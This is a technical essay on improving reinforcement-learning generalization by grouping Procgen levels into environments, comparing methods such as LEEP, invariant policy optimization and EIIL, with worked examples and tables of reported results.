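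There is some evidence that the ensemble rushed less, since it took 2.7 frames longer than the baseline to reach the coin on training levels. But the agent with Cutout, which used no groups, took 3.3 frames longer than the baseline, and the differences varied by about eight frames from level to level.

In a control experiment, Bertran and colleagues kept the subsets and the separate policies but let each policy collect its own data. This version did worse on new levels, and its ten policies agreed less with each other. Both versions used the same kind of partition, so the difference comes from which policies collected the data on the training levels. Grouping levels at random was therefore not enough to produce the full gain.

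### LEEP: four policies and a penalty on disagreement

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) uses random groups of training levels to estimate what the agent doesn't know. A limited set of training levels is compatible with many games. If policies trained on different random samples of the levels choose different actions, the training levels probably don't determine which action is right.

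One example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a map, or it can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, so looking through the windows can be the better strategy.

Their algorithm, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), trains four policies with separate networks on 200 Procgen levels. Each policy gets a bootstrap sample, which means that the program draws levels from the 200 with replacement, so some levels appear more than once and others not at all. The policies play only their own samples. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to an action and rescales the results to sum to 1:

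$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_j \pi_j(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_j \pi_j(a' \mid s)}.$$

Each policy then minimises its usual PPO loss plus a penalty for disagreeing with the combination:

$$L_i = L_i^{\text{PPO}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}\Big].$$

The sum over actions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical. The expectation is over the states that policy $i$ visits in its own levels. Ghosh and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$.

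In the blind jump example, suppose one policy always jumps and the other three jump 20% of the time and otherwise wait. The highest probabilities are 1 for jumping and 0.8 for waiting, so the combined policy jumps 56% of the time. The penalty is 0.59 for the policy that always jumps and 0.27 for each of the others. It pushes all four policies closer together, but it pushes the one with the memorised trick hardest.

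Ghosh and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the combined policy at the optimum is the best one for the average of the four samples. With a discount factor of 0.999, rewards of at most 1 and four policies, the proof needs $\alpha$ to be above about 350,000. The guarantee does not rule out memorisation, because the average of the four samples is the original training set with some levels counted more than others, and a policy that had memorised every level would also be optimal for it. Any protection against memorisation must therefore come from how the four policies learn, and the evidence for LEEP is experimental.

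The tests of LEEP used four games with large generalization gaps and five runs per game. LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish with less variation between runs. The gap between training and test returns was smaller for LEEP than for PPO in all four games. When agents were trained on only 50 mazes, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it had started from, while LEEP avoided this decline.

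The ablations, on Maze and Heist, changed one part at a time:

- Without the disagreement penalty, the ensemble still beat PPO but didn't match LEEP.
- Combining the policies by their average instead of their maximum lowered the test return.
- Distral, an older method for learning several tasks at once, learned the training levels faster but didn't bring the same gain on new ones.

Distral also trains several policies and penalises disagreement, but it penalises each policy for differing from a separately learned central policy. Ghosh and colleagues think the partition explains much of the difference, because each LEEP policy trains on a random sample of levels from the whole game, while multi-task methods train each policy on one task or one of several disjoint parts. This is plausible, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't confirm it.

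### How much of the gain comes from the groups

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) later reported numerical scores for LEEP in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*. They ran both methods for 50 million steps on 200 levels, with eight runs per game. The table shows returns on new levels of the four original games.

| Game | PPO | LEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.78 ± 0.39 | 6.78 ± 0.21 |
| Heist | 2.54 ± 0.45 | 4.42 ± 0.57 |
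| BigFish | 3.82 ± 1.98 | 5.50 ± 0.41 |
| Dodgeball | 3.71 ± 0.55 | 4.58 ± 0.47 |

LEEP did much worse on other games. In the comparison on all 16 games, it scored higher than PPO in three and lower in 13 after 25 million steps. In Miner, LEEP scored 1.1 and PPO 7.8. LEEP's return on Miner's training levels was only 1.9, compared with 11.3 for PPO, so it had failed to learn the game. One possible cause is that LEEP divides its frames among four networks, while PPO gives them all to one. Another is that Ghosh and colleagues chose $\alpha$ on Maze alone. Zisselman and colleagues used the original code and settings, and used the published score where they couldn't reproduce it.

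They also ran a test that comes close to removing the partition. They trained every PPO agent in an ensemble on the same 200 mazes and took a random action whenever too few agents agreed. The ensemble scored 6.2 on new mazes, compared with 5.6 for a single PPO agent and 6.6 for LEEP, so it achieved more than half of LEEP's gain without groups. The comparison is rough, because the ensemble also had no disagreement penalty and combined its policies differently. The score rose to 8.2 when a policy trained to explore replaced the random actions. In Maze, how the ensemble responded to disagreement mattered more than whether its agents had trained on different levels.

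Ghosh and colleagues' own account of generalization helps explain this. In one of their experiments, an agent had to keep guessing the label of a picture until it was right. A standard agent repeated the same wrong guess and did worse than one that guessed at random after its first error. An ensemble whose members disagree also mixes its actions, which can free an agent that is stuck in a maze even if the ensemble hasn't learned more stable features.

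Ensembles can also help without groups in other tasks. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained new networks, all on the same data, to copy a finished agent and averaged their outputs. In a task where a simulated arm had to reach a target, the return in new positions was 0.78 with one network, 0.86 with ten and 0.98 with 100, while the return in the training positions stayed at 1.17.

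Bertran and colleagues did not compare their ensemble with one in which all ten policies learn from all 500 levels, so we can't tell how much of the 0.74 comes from the subsets and how much from averaging ten policies. Neither method was compared with a version that used one policy per level or per theme. I think the two papers are good evidence that ensembles can reduce memorisation, but weak evidence that random groups are better environments for an invariance penalty than single levels.

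### How many groups

Published experiments that vary only the number of random level groups are hard to find. Ghosh and colleagues used four policies because fitting more in GPU memory would have slowed training considerably, and Bertran and colleagues report results only for ten subsets.

The closest experiment is in *Divide-and-Conquer Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh, Singh and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper with the same first author. Its method divides a robot's starting situations into groups, trains one policy per group with a penalty on disagreement between policies, and regularly merges the policies into one. The experiment varied the number of groups while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The groups came from k-means, which puts similar situations together, except in a last variant with four groups drawn by hand. The table shows the average return.

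| Task | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups | 4 groups by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block | 14.7 | 55.3 | 51.0 | 44.5 |
| Throwing a block | 42.0 | 41.3 | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| Catching a ball | 39.2 | 48.9 | 43.8 | 35.8 |
| Walking to a target | 145.2 | 146.3 | 133.4 | 81.7 |
| Climbing stairs | 1,041 | 1,138 | 1,085 | 1,218 |

Among the automatic partitions, four groups were best or nearly best in every task. Ghosh, Singh and colleagues explain that large groups have noisy gradients, while small ones make it harder for learning in one situation to carry over to similar ones. But in the walking task, changing how they formed the four groups hurt performance far more than changing the number of groups. These groups weren't random and the robots weren't tested on held-out levels, so the result is weak evidence about the right number for Procgen, and the rest of the advice here is based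 on arithmetic.

For a variance penalty on a single network, the number of groups determines how strong the penalty is and how much it varies with the random assignment of levels to groups. The next table assumes 500 levels and disjoint groups. Its last column shows how far the penalty from a single random grouping typically is from the expected penalty, if the levels' values are roughly normally distributed.

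| Groups | Levels in each | Share of the per-level penalty | Typical departure from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 0.2% | 141% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.8% | 70% |
| 10 | 50 | 1.8% | 47% |
| 50 | 10 | 9.8% | 19% |
| 500 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

With two groups, a harmless feature can easily receive several times its expected penalty because the random split was uneven. More groups make this less likely. A designer who compares group counts should also keep the overall strength of the penalty constant. If the ordinary loss is an average over all the data, going from ten groups to 50 at the same $\beta$ makes the penalty 5.4 times as strong. If the loss is a sum over environments, as in the V-REx formula, the loss grows almost as fast as the penalty, so the balance between them hardly changes.

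An ensemble with one policy per group involves a different trade-off. In the earlier example, the consensus would make the blind jump 60% of the time with two groups, 28% with ten and 22% with 50. Going from ten groups to 50 therefore lowers the rate only a little, but it also cuts each policy's share of the levels from 50 to ten, which makes memorisation easier. For 500 levels, about ten groups looks reasonable.

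### Overlapping groups and new deals

If each of LEEP's bootstrap samples consists of 200 draws, the usual size, it contains about 127 different levels, whereas four disjoint groups would have 50 each. Having more levels helps each policy to learn the game, but it also means that the policies share levels. On average, about four of the 200 levels appear in none of the samples and about 32 appear in all four. All four policies can memorise those 32 levels without disagreeing.

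Overlap between groups has no such benefit for a variance penalty on a single network. It only weakens the penalty, because the expected difference among four bootstrap samples is about a quarter of the difference among four disjoint groups.

Whether to keep the groups fixed also depends on the method. An ensemble needs fixed groups, because each policy is useful only while it hasn't trained on the other groups' levels. If the program randomly split the levels into ten new groups after every pass, each policy would have trained on about 65% of the levels after ten passes.

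With a single network, regrouping the levels at random during training is better than keeping one random grouping. A fixed grouping penalises the same accidental differences throughout training, while frequent regrouping averages them out. This leaves the per-level penalty multiplied by $(m-1)/(N-1)$, so the designer could usually get the same result by treating each level as its own environment and lowering $\beta$. Because regrouping changes which levels are in each group, the designer would also have to keep running averages by level rather than by group, and combine them after each regrouping.

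## Grouping levels by theme or another known factor

Random groups don't expose the painted arrow, but a designer who suspects that the theme misleads the agent can put the forest levels in one environment and the desert levels in another. The same approach works for any factor whose value the designer can look up for each level, such as the enemy sprites or the colour of a key. It takes four steps:

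1. Name the nuisance, a factor that varies between levels but shouldn't affect which action is good.
2. Record its value for every training level.
3. Collect many levels for each value, so that one odd level can't dominate its group.
4. Balance everything else, so that the groups contain similar mixes of layouts, enemies and difficulty.

Choosing the nuisance is partly a matter of judgement, but an experiment can help. In *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ko and Ok (2022) trained agents on 200 Procgen levels modified to have a single background, then tested them on the same levels with new backgrounds and, separately, on new levels. The table shows the average scores of ordinary PPO agents over five runs.

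| Game | Training levels | Same levels, new backgrounds | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 5.63 ± 1.12 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 4.83 ± 0.88 |
| Heist | 9.20 ± 0.46 | 5.18 ± 1.53 | 4.13 ± 1.39 |

In Chaser, the agents' scores fell by 85% with new backgrounds. They fell by only 14% on new levels, which is within the spread between runs. In Heist, each change lowered scores by roughly half. The background is therefore the first factor to suspect in this version of Chaser, while partitioning Heist levels by background could address only part of the problem. These agents trained with only one background, so they probably depend on it more than ordinary Procgen agents do.

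### Building the groups in Procgen

The *Procgen Benchmark* documentation lists several options that affect how a level looks or which levels the agent plays. EnvPool, another package that runs these games, uses the same names for the artwork and seed options.

| Option | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `use_backgrounds` | `True` | `False` replaces the drawn backgrounds with black |
| `restrict_themes` | `False` | `True` limits a game with several themes to one |
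| `use_monochrome_assets` | `False` | `True` draws objects as rectangles of a single colour |
| `use_generated_assets` | `False` | `True` replaces the artwork with randomly generated images |
| `distribution_mode` | `"hard"` | Selects easy, hard or a game-specific variant |
| `start_level`, `num_levels` | `0`, `0` | Set the lowest seed and the number of levels, where 0 levels means no limit |

None of these options lets the designer select the desert theme, but they allow cruder groups, such as the same 200 seeds once with drawn backgrounds and once with black ones. Before training, the designer should compare a few frames to confirm that each seed still gives the same layout after the change and, with `use_monochrome_assets`, that the objects remain distinguishable. In FruitBot the player has to collect fruit and avoid everything else, which is hard if the fruit and the other objects are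 similar rectangles.

Using the same seeds in both groups removes a source of noise. In the invented game, the wider ledge is the stable cue. If the two themes have different sets of 100 levels, the ledge still gets a penalty of about 0.0008 by chance. If both themes have the same 100 layouts, the ledge is correct in the same levels in both, so its penalty is exactly zero.

To group levels by their actual themes, the designer has to install Procgen from source and add a few lines of C++. The documentation's example exports the number of keys the player holds in Heist. It declares a new integer in `vecgame.cpp` and sets its value in the game's own file, which then appears in the `info` dictionary at every step. The designer could export a theme number the same way, and would need only one frame per seed to label all the training levels.

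Procgen doesn't deliberately tie themes to difficulty, which makes the groups easier to balance. According to the US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark*, an extension of Procgen, standard Procgen chooses each level's background, sprites and platform difficulty independently. Small training sets can still be unbalanced by chance. If half of all levels are hard and each theme has 100 levels, the share of hard levels typically differs between two themes by about 7 percentage points. With ten levels per theme, the typical difference is about 22 points.

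*C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) exposes over 200 parameters across the 16 games, including the number of sections in a level, the size of the map and the agent's speed. In the original Procgen, all parallel copies of a game share one difficulty mode, and nobody can change the settings once the copies are running. In C-Procgen, the argument `context_options` gives each copy its own settings, `set_context_to` changes them between episodes, and `get_context` returns the values used in an episode. In Ninja, a designer could set `min_num_sections` and `max_num_sections` to the same number in every group, so that no theme has longer levels than another. The kinds of parameter that Tan and colleagues describe control rules, rewards and layout rather than artwork, so the designer would still need the theme labels.

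Many of these parameters affect which action is best, so they are not nuisances. The Ninja parameter `air_control`, for example, presumably changes how far the player can steer during a jump, so the same gap may call for a different action at each value. If levels were grouped by `air_control`, the invariance penalty would favor a single policy across all its values, even where different actions are needed.

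The designer also has to balance the number of frames from each theme. Tan and colleagues point out that settings with longer episodes contribute more samples. If forest episodes last 60 frames and desert episodes last 30, a batch with equal numbers of episodes from each has two-thirds of its frames from the forest. Averaging the loss within each theme before combining the themes corrects the weights, although the desert average remains noisier. Episode lengths can change as the agent improves, so batches that are balanced at the start of training may not stay balanced.

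### Coloured keys, distractors and doors

Sonar and colleagues ran the main tests of this approach in reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, invariant policy optimization, keeps one policy for each environment. The agent acts on the average of these policies, and PPO updates them in turn.

They tried three partitions, each based on a factor that they controlled:

| Task | What defines an environment | Training data | Test |
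|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching a key and opening a door in a small grid | Colour of the key | 48 levels, half with red keys and half with green | 50 levels with grey keys |
| Linear control | How the distracting inputs depend on the state | 2 to 10 environments | A new environment |
| Opening a door with a robot's hook | Friction in the hinge | 32 door settings, split 75/25 between friction 0 and friction 0.1 | 100 doors at each of five higher frictions |

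In the key task, both methods earned a reward of 0.94 with the training colours. With grey keys, invariant policy optimization earned 0.85 ± 0.03 and PPO 0.80 ± 0.12, over ten seeds. Sonar and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance could easily explain it. The smaller spread of invariant policy optimization is better evidence for the method, since PPO's results varied four times as much from seed to seed.

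The linear control task gives much clearer results. The system's state consists of 20 numbers. The agent receives 20 inputs that contain all the information about the state, along with 1,000 distracting inputs. Each distracting input is also a mixture of the state's numbers, but the mixture changes between environments. The table shows the cost in a new environment (lower is better). A policy with direct access to the state has a cost of 32.1.

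| Method | 2 environments | 5 environments | 10 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on pooled data | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 78.6 ± 5.4 | 68.8 ± 3.9 |
| Same, with a two-layer linear policy | 86.2 ± 3.0 | 64.5 ± 1.9 | 51.4 ± 1.0 |
| Invariant policy optimization | 78.8 ± 3.5 | 52.3 ± 1.8 | 43.2 ± 1.1 |

Here every advantage of invariant policy optimization exceeds the spread across the ten seeds. Compared with plain gradient descent, it removes 29% of the excess cost above 32.1 with two environments and 70% with ten. But the advantage depends on the number of distracting inputs. With five environments and only 100 distracting inputs, the two-layer policy, which trained on pooled data and ignored the partition, had a cost of 36.3, compared with 42.5 for invariant policy optimization.

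In the door task, invariant policy optimization opened 99.0% of the doors at friction 1.1, compared with 96.6% for PPO. The 2.4-point difference is slightly larger than either method's spread over five seeds. At frictions from 1.2 to 1.5, invariant policy optimization led by 2 to 4 points, but spreads of up to 14 points make those differences inconclusive. The robots' techniques differed more. With invariant policy optimization, the robot learned to pull the handle with the inside of the hook on all five seeds. With PPO, it did so on one seed, used the outside of the hook on three, and mixed the two on the other. Using the outside works at low friction but is less reliable when the door is stiff.

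Sonar and colleagues' experiments on all three tasks lack a control that runs the same algorithm on the same data split at random, for example into two groups of 24 levels that each contain both key colours. Averaging several policies can improve generalization by itself, as the ensemble experiments in Procgen suggest, so without this control we can't tell how much of the improvement came from grouping by colour.

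### One hidden game, several renderings

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise condition under which a factor changes only a level's appearance. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of a game in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In the paper's setting, all environments share the hidden states $s$, the dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and the rewards $R(s, a)$. Each environment $e$ has its own rendering rule $q_e(o \mid s)$, which turns a hidden state into an observation. The "block" condition adds that two different hidden states never produce the same observation, even in different environments.

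A theme that changes only the artwork satisfies the first part, but single Procgen frames can violate the block condition for a reason unrelated to the theme. The current version of CoinRun doesn't show the player's velocity, so a rising player and a falling one can produce the same frame. In some games, the `paint_vel_info` option draws the velocity in a corner of the screen. A network with memory could also infer it from earlier frames.

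Zhang and colleagues tested a method that learns features with two aims. The features should predict the next state and the reward through one model that all environments share, and a classifier should be unable to tell from them which environment the agent is in. The experiments used simulated robots, with ten seeds each:

- With two background colours in training and two others in the test, their method predicted the robot's movements better than a model trained on pooled data. The error of invariant risk minimization started much higher and fell slowly, and they found it "very brittle to tune".
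- With two camera angles in training and a new one in the test, the agent imitated an expert. After considerable tuning, invariant risk minimization did better than their own method. They suggest that the fixed set of recorded data may have helped it.
- In a task of swinging up a pole, they added scaled copies of the state variables, as in the V-REx paper's test. Their method had a smaller gap between training and test returns than either pooled training or invariant risk minimization applied to the value function.

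The second result is consistent with the earlier concern that environments are harder to compare when the agent's policy is changing. It also suggests that a designer who knows which factor to group levels by should first try the penalty on recorded expert play.

*Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Li, François-Lavet et al., 2021) uses the background directly as the environment label. A classifier predicts the background from the agent's features. The program reverses the sign of the classifier's gradient before passing it to the network that produces those features, so the classifier learns to recognise the background while the network learns features that make it harder to predict. The weight of the reversed gradient rises from 0 to 1 over the first million steps, because the classifier's early predictions are mostly noise.

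They trained agents on four simulated robot tasks with four still backgrounds and tested them on two other backgrounds. Their method had higher test returns than standard algorithms in all four tasks, though with only three seeds per method. They then replaced the still images with videos. On the cheetah-running task, their method's performance fell by 23.5% in the video whose features lay furthest from those in training. The algorithm their method builds on lost 74.1% in its own furthest video, which may not be the same video.

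| Work | Factors used as labels | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar and colleagues | Key colour, distractors, friction | One rule for choosing actions from the features is best in every environment |
| Zhang and colleagues | Background colour, camera angle, scale of extra inputs | Hidden states, dynamics and rewards; each observation also identifies its hidden state |
| Li and colleagues | Background image | Hidden states, dynamics and rewards |

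These assumptions differ on friction. Friction changes how the door moves, not just how it is rendered, so it would not qualify under the block condition. It could still qualify under Sonar and colleagues' assumption if pulling with the inside of the hook is the best technique at every friction value.

The classifier methods of Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues also require the features to be equally common in every environment, because they push towards $\phi(o) \perp E$. Invariant risk minimization requires only the condition given earlier, $a^* \perp E \mid \phi(o)$. Backgrounds that the experimenter pastes behind a robot satisfy both conditions, because they have nothing to do with the task. Game themes may satisfy only the condition for invariant risk minimization.

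### When the designer labels the wrong factor

Grouping levels by theme can't expose a nuisance that misleads equally often in every theme. Suppose the invented game also has two sets of enemy sprites, and every theme uses each set in half of its levels. An enemy stands on the correct side in 90% of the levels with the first set and 60% of those with the second. The enemy is therefore on the correct side in 75% of each theme's levels, so the penalty on its position is zero. Grouping by sprite set would raise that penalty to 0.0225, the same as the arrow's penalty when levels are grouped by theme.

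The designer could combine theme and sprite set to form four environments of 50 levels, which would expose both cues. But the environments shrink quickly as factors are added. Five factors with two values each would split the 200 levels into 32 environments of about six levels. The designer could instead compute one penalty for the partition by theme and another for the partition by sprite set, and add them, which keeps 100 levels in each environment. However, the summed penalty can fail to penalize a cue whose reliability depends on the combination of factors. For example, if a cue is correct in 90% of the levels for two combinations that share neither theme nor sprite set, and in 60% for the other two, it averages 75% in each theme and in each sprite set.

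Ko and Ok provide evidence that removing one nuisance can leave the others in place. After ordinary training, they taught the network to give the same action probabilities for a frame and a randomly recoloured copy. Averaged over seven games, the network then scored 2.11 times as high as PPO on new backgrounds but only 0.87 times as high on new levels. Their method compares two versions of the same frame and doesn't need environments, but a penalty on themes could have the same limitation. They also found, in tests with cropped frames, that the network lost this consistency when the extra training stopped early, so a designer should keep the penalty active until the end of training.

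### When the theme goes with layout or difficulty

The method of Li and colleagues can remove information that the agent needs if the groups differ in more than the nuisance. Suppose 60% of forest frames show a gap ahead, compared with 20% of desert frames, and the right action is to jump exactly when there is a gap. A classifier given only whether there is a gap can predict the theme correctly 70% of the time, so the method would push the network to discard that information. Without it, the best fixed action is not to jump, which is correct in only 60% of the frames. Invariant risk minimization does not penalize using the gap, because jumping is the right response to a gap in both themes.

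Differences in difficulty affect the penalties as well. Suppose the wider ledge is correct in 90% of easy levels and 70% of hard ones, whatever the theme. Its penalty then depends on how the designer distributes the hard levels:

| Hard levels in the forest | Hard levels in the desert | Ledge's success rates | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.0100 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.84 and 0.76 | 0.0016 |
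| 50% | 50% | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0 |

When all the desert levels are hard, the ledge receives nearly half the penalty of the arrow (0.0225), although the theme doesn't affect it. Small imbalances matter much less, because the variance grows with the square of the difference. With 100 levels per theme, the shares of hard levels would have to differ by about 28 percentage points to add as much to the penalty as chance does.

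The designer can balance difficulty by a property of the level, such as the number of sections or enemies, rather than by the agent's score. Procgen's `distribution_mode` is too coarse for this because, as Tan and colleagues show, some easy-mode levels are harder than levels in the hard mode.

Balancing fails if a generator never makes certain combinations. If every underwater level has floating platforms and no level on land does, no choice of seeds can separate the theme from the layout. The designer would have to change the generator so it can produce the same layout in both themes, or group by something else.

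### When two or three values are too few

In the key task, an agent trained on two key colours can fail on a third. The grid-world represents colours by integers, with 0 for red, 1 for green and 5 for grey. Sonar and colleagues chose grey for the test because its number is furthest from the other two. Suppose an agent picks up a key of colour $c$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(2 - 0.5c)})$. It then picks up red keys 88% of the time, green keys 82% of the time and grey keys 38% of the time.

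With red and green as the two environments, the variance of these rates is about 0.001. If the agent makes one such choice per level, chance alone adds almost 0.003 with 24 levels per colour, so the real difference is easy to miss. A third training colour with a number close to 5 would raise the variance to about 0.05. Values that lie far apart are therefore more useful than values that are merely convenient. Backgrounds have no natural order, so it is harder to tell which ones are far apart.

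In the linear control task, the policy has 1,000 weights on the distracting inputs for each of its 20 outputs. Each environment after the first adds 20 equations that these weights must satisfy if the policy is to act the same way in all of them. Ten environments therefore give 180 equations, too few to determine the 1,000 weights. Ruling out every use of the distractors would take 51 environments, which is broadly what the theorems on environment diversity would lead us to expect. This helps to explain why the cost with ten environments is still 43.2 rather than 32.1. The door task shows a similar limit. When invariant policy optimization was trained at frictions 0 and 0.1, its success rate fell from 99% at friction 1.1 to 81% at 1.5.

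Standard Procgen tests don't reveal this problem, because the test levels use the same themes as the training levels. They can also fail to show the benefit of a good partition. The painted arrow is correct in 75% of the training levels and would be correct about as often in new levels with the same mix of forest and desert, so training the agent to ignore it might not raise the test score.

The extension from the US Army Research Lab can withhold some values of a factor during training. Setting `train_holdout_type="background"` and `train_holdout_frac=0.5` removes about half the backgrounds. Depending on the game, the extension can also withhold player sprites, enemy sprites or platform difficulty, but it supports none of these in Chaser or Plunder. If the evaluation then uses the full range of backgrounds, about half the test levels will have backgrounds the agent saw in training. An agent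 that scores 8 on familiar backgrounds and 4 on new ones would appear to score about 6.

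## Inferring the environments from the data

Grouping levels by theme helps only if the designer suspects that the agent relies on the theme. If the agent relies on a shortcut nobody has thought of, an algorithm might still find it by searching for a partition of the levels in which the agent's features look unstable. Most such methods come from supervised learning, and they depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

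### Searching for the worst partition

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method called EIIL, which later papers often use as a baseline. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on all the data. This is the reference model $\tilde\Phi$.
2. Keep the reference model fixed. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and adjust these probabilities to make the invariance penalty as large as possible.
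3. Draw each example's environment from its probabilities, then train a new model from scratch with an invariance penalty on those environments.

With the gradient penalty from IRMv1, the second step is

$$\tilde R^e(\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i), y_i), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_q \sum_e \big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, \tilde R^e(w \cdot \tilde\Phi, q)\big\|.$$

IRMv1 changes the features to shrink this gradient, while EIIL first changes the assignments to enlarge it. Because the assignments are probabilities, gradient ascent can improve them. Creager and colleagues used two environments in their experiments.

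In the invented game with 200 levels, suppose the reference model follows the painted arrow (the spurious cue) with 75% confidence, which fits the pooled levels. The derivative is −0.27 in each of the 150 levels where the arrow is correct and +0.82 in each of the other 50. These cancel out over all 200 levels, so the pooled data don't reveal a problem. The search puts the 150 levels in one environment and the 50 in the other, because this split makes the penalty largest. The arrow's success rates are then 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.0225 when levels are grouped by theme. If the arrow and the wider ledge (the stable cue) fail independently within each theme, the ledge is correct in 80% of the levels in both environments, so its variance is 0. This partition is better than the one by theme, and the designer didn't need to know that themes exist to find it.

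Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit task described earlier, in which colour usually agrees with the label in training but rarely in the test. The label records whether the digit is below five, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong.

| Method | Environments | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| IRM | Supplied with the data | 71.1% | 65.5% |
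| EIIL with IRM | Inferred | 73.7% | 68.4% |

A classifier that recognised shapes perfectly and ignored colour would score 75%. EIIL's lead of 2.9 points over IRM is about as large as the spread between runs, so the safer conclusion is that inferred environments did as well as the supplied ones. Inferred environments might do better because the relationship between colour and label can vary more between them. The chance that an image of a given colour has a given label differs by only 0.1 between the supplied environments, but it would differ by 1 if one environment held all the images whose colour agrees with the label and the other held the rest.

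### Which feature the reference model has learned

In the invented game, EIIL would probably penalise the wrong cue. The ledge is correct in 80% of the levels and the arrow in 75%, so ordinary training relies more on the ledge.

| Reference model follows | Sizes of the inferred environments | Variance of the arrow's success rates | Variance of the ledge's success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arrow (spurious) | 150 and 50 levels | 0.25 | 0 |
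| The ledge (stable) | 160 and 40 levels | 0 | 0.25 |

EIIL infers environments in which whatever the reference model uses looks unstable. It works on Colored MNIST because colour predicts the label correctly in 85% of the training images and shape in 75%, so the reference model learns colour. Creager and colleagues confirmed this by varying the share of flipped labels. When the share was above 20%, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the supplied environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, shape was the better predictor, so the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed. With a hand-coded reference model that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

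The reference model doesn't have to rely only on the shortcut. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the hardest test group is waterbirds on land. Creager and colleagues raised accuracy on this group from 60.3% to 78.7% by combining the inferred environments with a method that trains on the worst-performing group. Reference models worked better on Waterbirds when their training stopped early, perhaps because networks learn simple features such as background colour first.

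It is hard to know when to stop training the reference model. In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) combined EIIL with IRM on the same photographs and got 68.6% on waterbirds on land, below the 72.8% of ordinary training. Training the reference model for 500 steps instead of 100 raised the validation score slightly, from 94.7% to 95.8%, but changed the test results greatly. The validation images had the same shortcut as the training images, so they couldn't show which reference model was better.

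Memorisation makes it harder to infer environments from game levels. Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun agents failed in only about four of their 500 training levels, which leaves few failures to sort the levels by. A designer would need a reference agent that still fails in many levels because of the shortcut, such as one from early in training. But an early agent also fails because it can't yet jump properly, so the search could separate easy levels from hard ones.

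### Two games with the same data

A better search can't remove the dependence on the reference model, because the data alone don't always determine which feature is stable. *ZIN* shows this with a small example that carries over directly to levels. Suppose two games have 400 levels each, and every level has one choice between left and right and two cues, a rope and a torch. For each game, the table counts the levels in which each cue points the correct way.

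| | Both correct | Only the rope | Only the torch | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, environment 1 | 120 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Game 1, environment 2 | 135 | 15 | 45 | 5 |
| Game 1, all levels | 255 | 45 | 85 | 15 |
| Game 2, environment 1 | 136 | 24 | 34 | 6 |
| Game 2, environment 2 | 119 | 21 | 51 | 9 |
| Game 2, all levels | 255 | 45 | 85 | 15 |

In game 1 the rope is the stable cue because it is correct in 75% of the levels in both environments, while the torch is correct in 80% and 90%. In game 2 the torch is stable at 85%, while the rope is correct in 80% and 70%. The environment labels make it clear which cue is stable. If they are removed, the two games produce exactly the same data, so any algorithm that uses only the pooled levels must give the same answer for both games and be wrong about one.

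*ZIN* proves that for any pooled data containing spurious features, some other process could have generated the same data with different stable features. Training on more levels or using a larger network therefore wouldn't help identify which features are stable.

The paper also tested this on a variant of Colored MNIST in which colour was the stable feature and shape the spurious one, as in game 2. EIIL scored 67.2% on the original task but only 17.8% on the variant. On the variant, ordinary training scored 80.1% and IRM with the true environments scored 84.7%. Inferring the environments was therefore far worse than ordinary training when the assumption about the reference model was wrong.

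### What extra information has to provide

*ZIN* gets around the impossibility by using extra information $Z$ about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. A function $\rho(Z)$ assigns examples to environments, and the algorithm searches for the function that makes the penalty largest. Unlike EIIL, ZIN must assign examples with the same $Z$ to the same environment.

Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the answer $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, $X_v$ for the stable features and $X_s^k$ for the spurious feature number $k$. The information must satisfy two conditions:

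$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for each } k \text{ and some } \rho.$$

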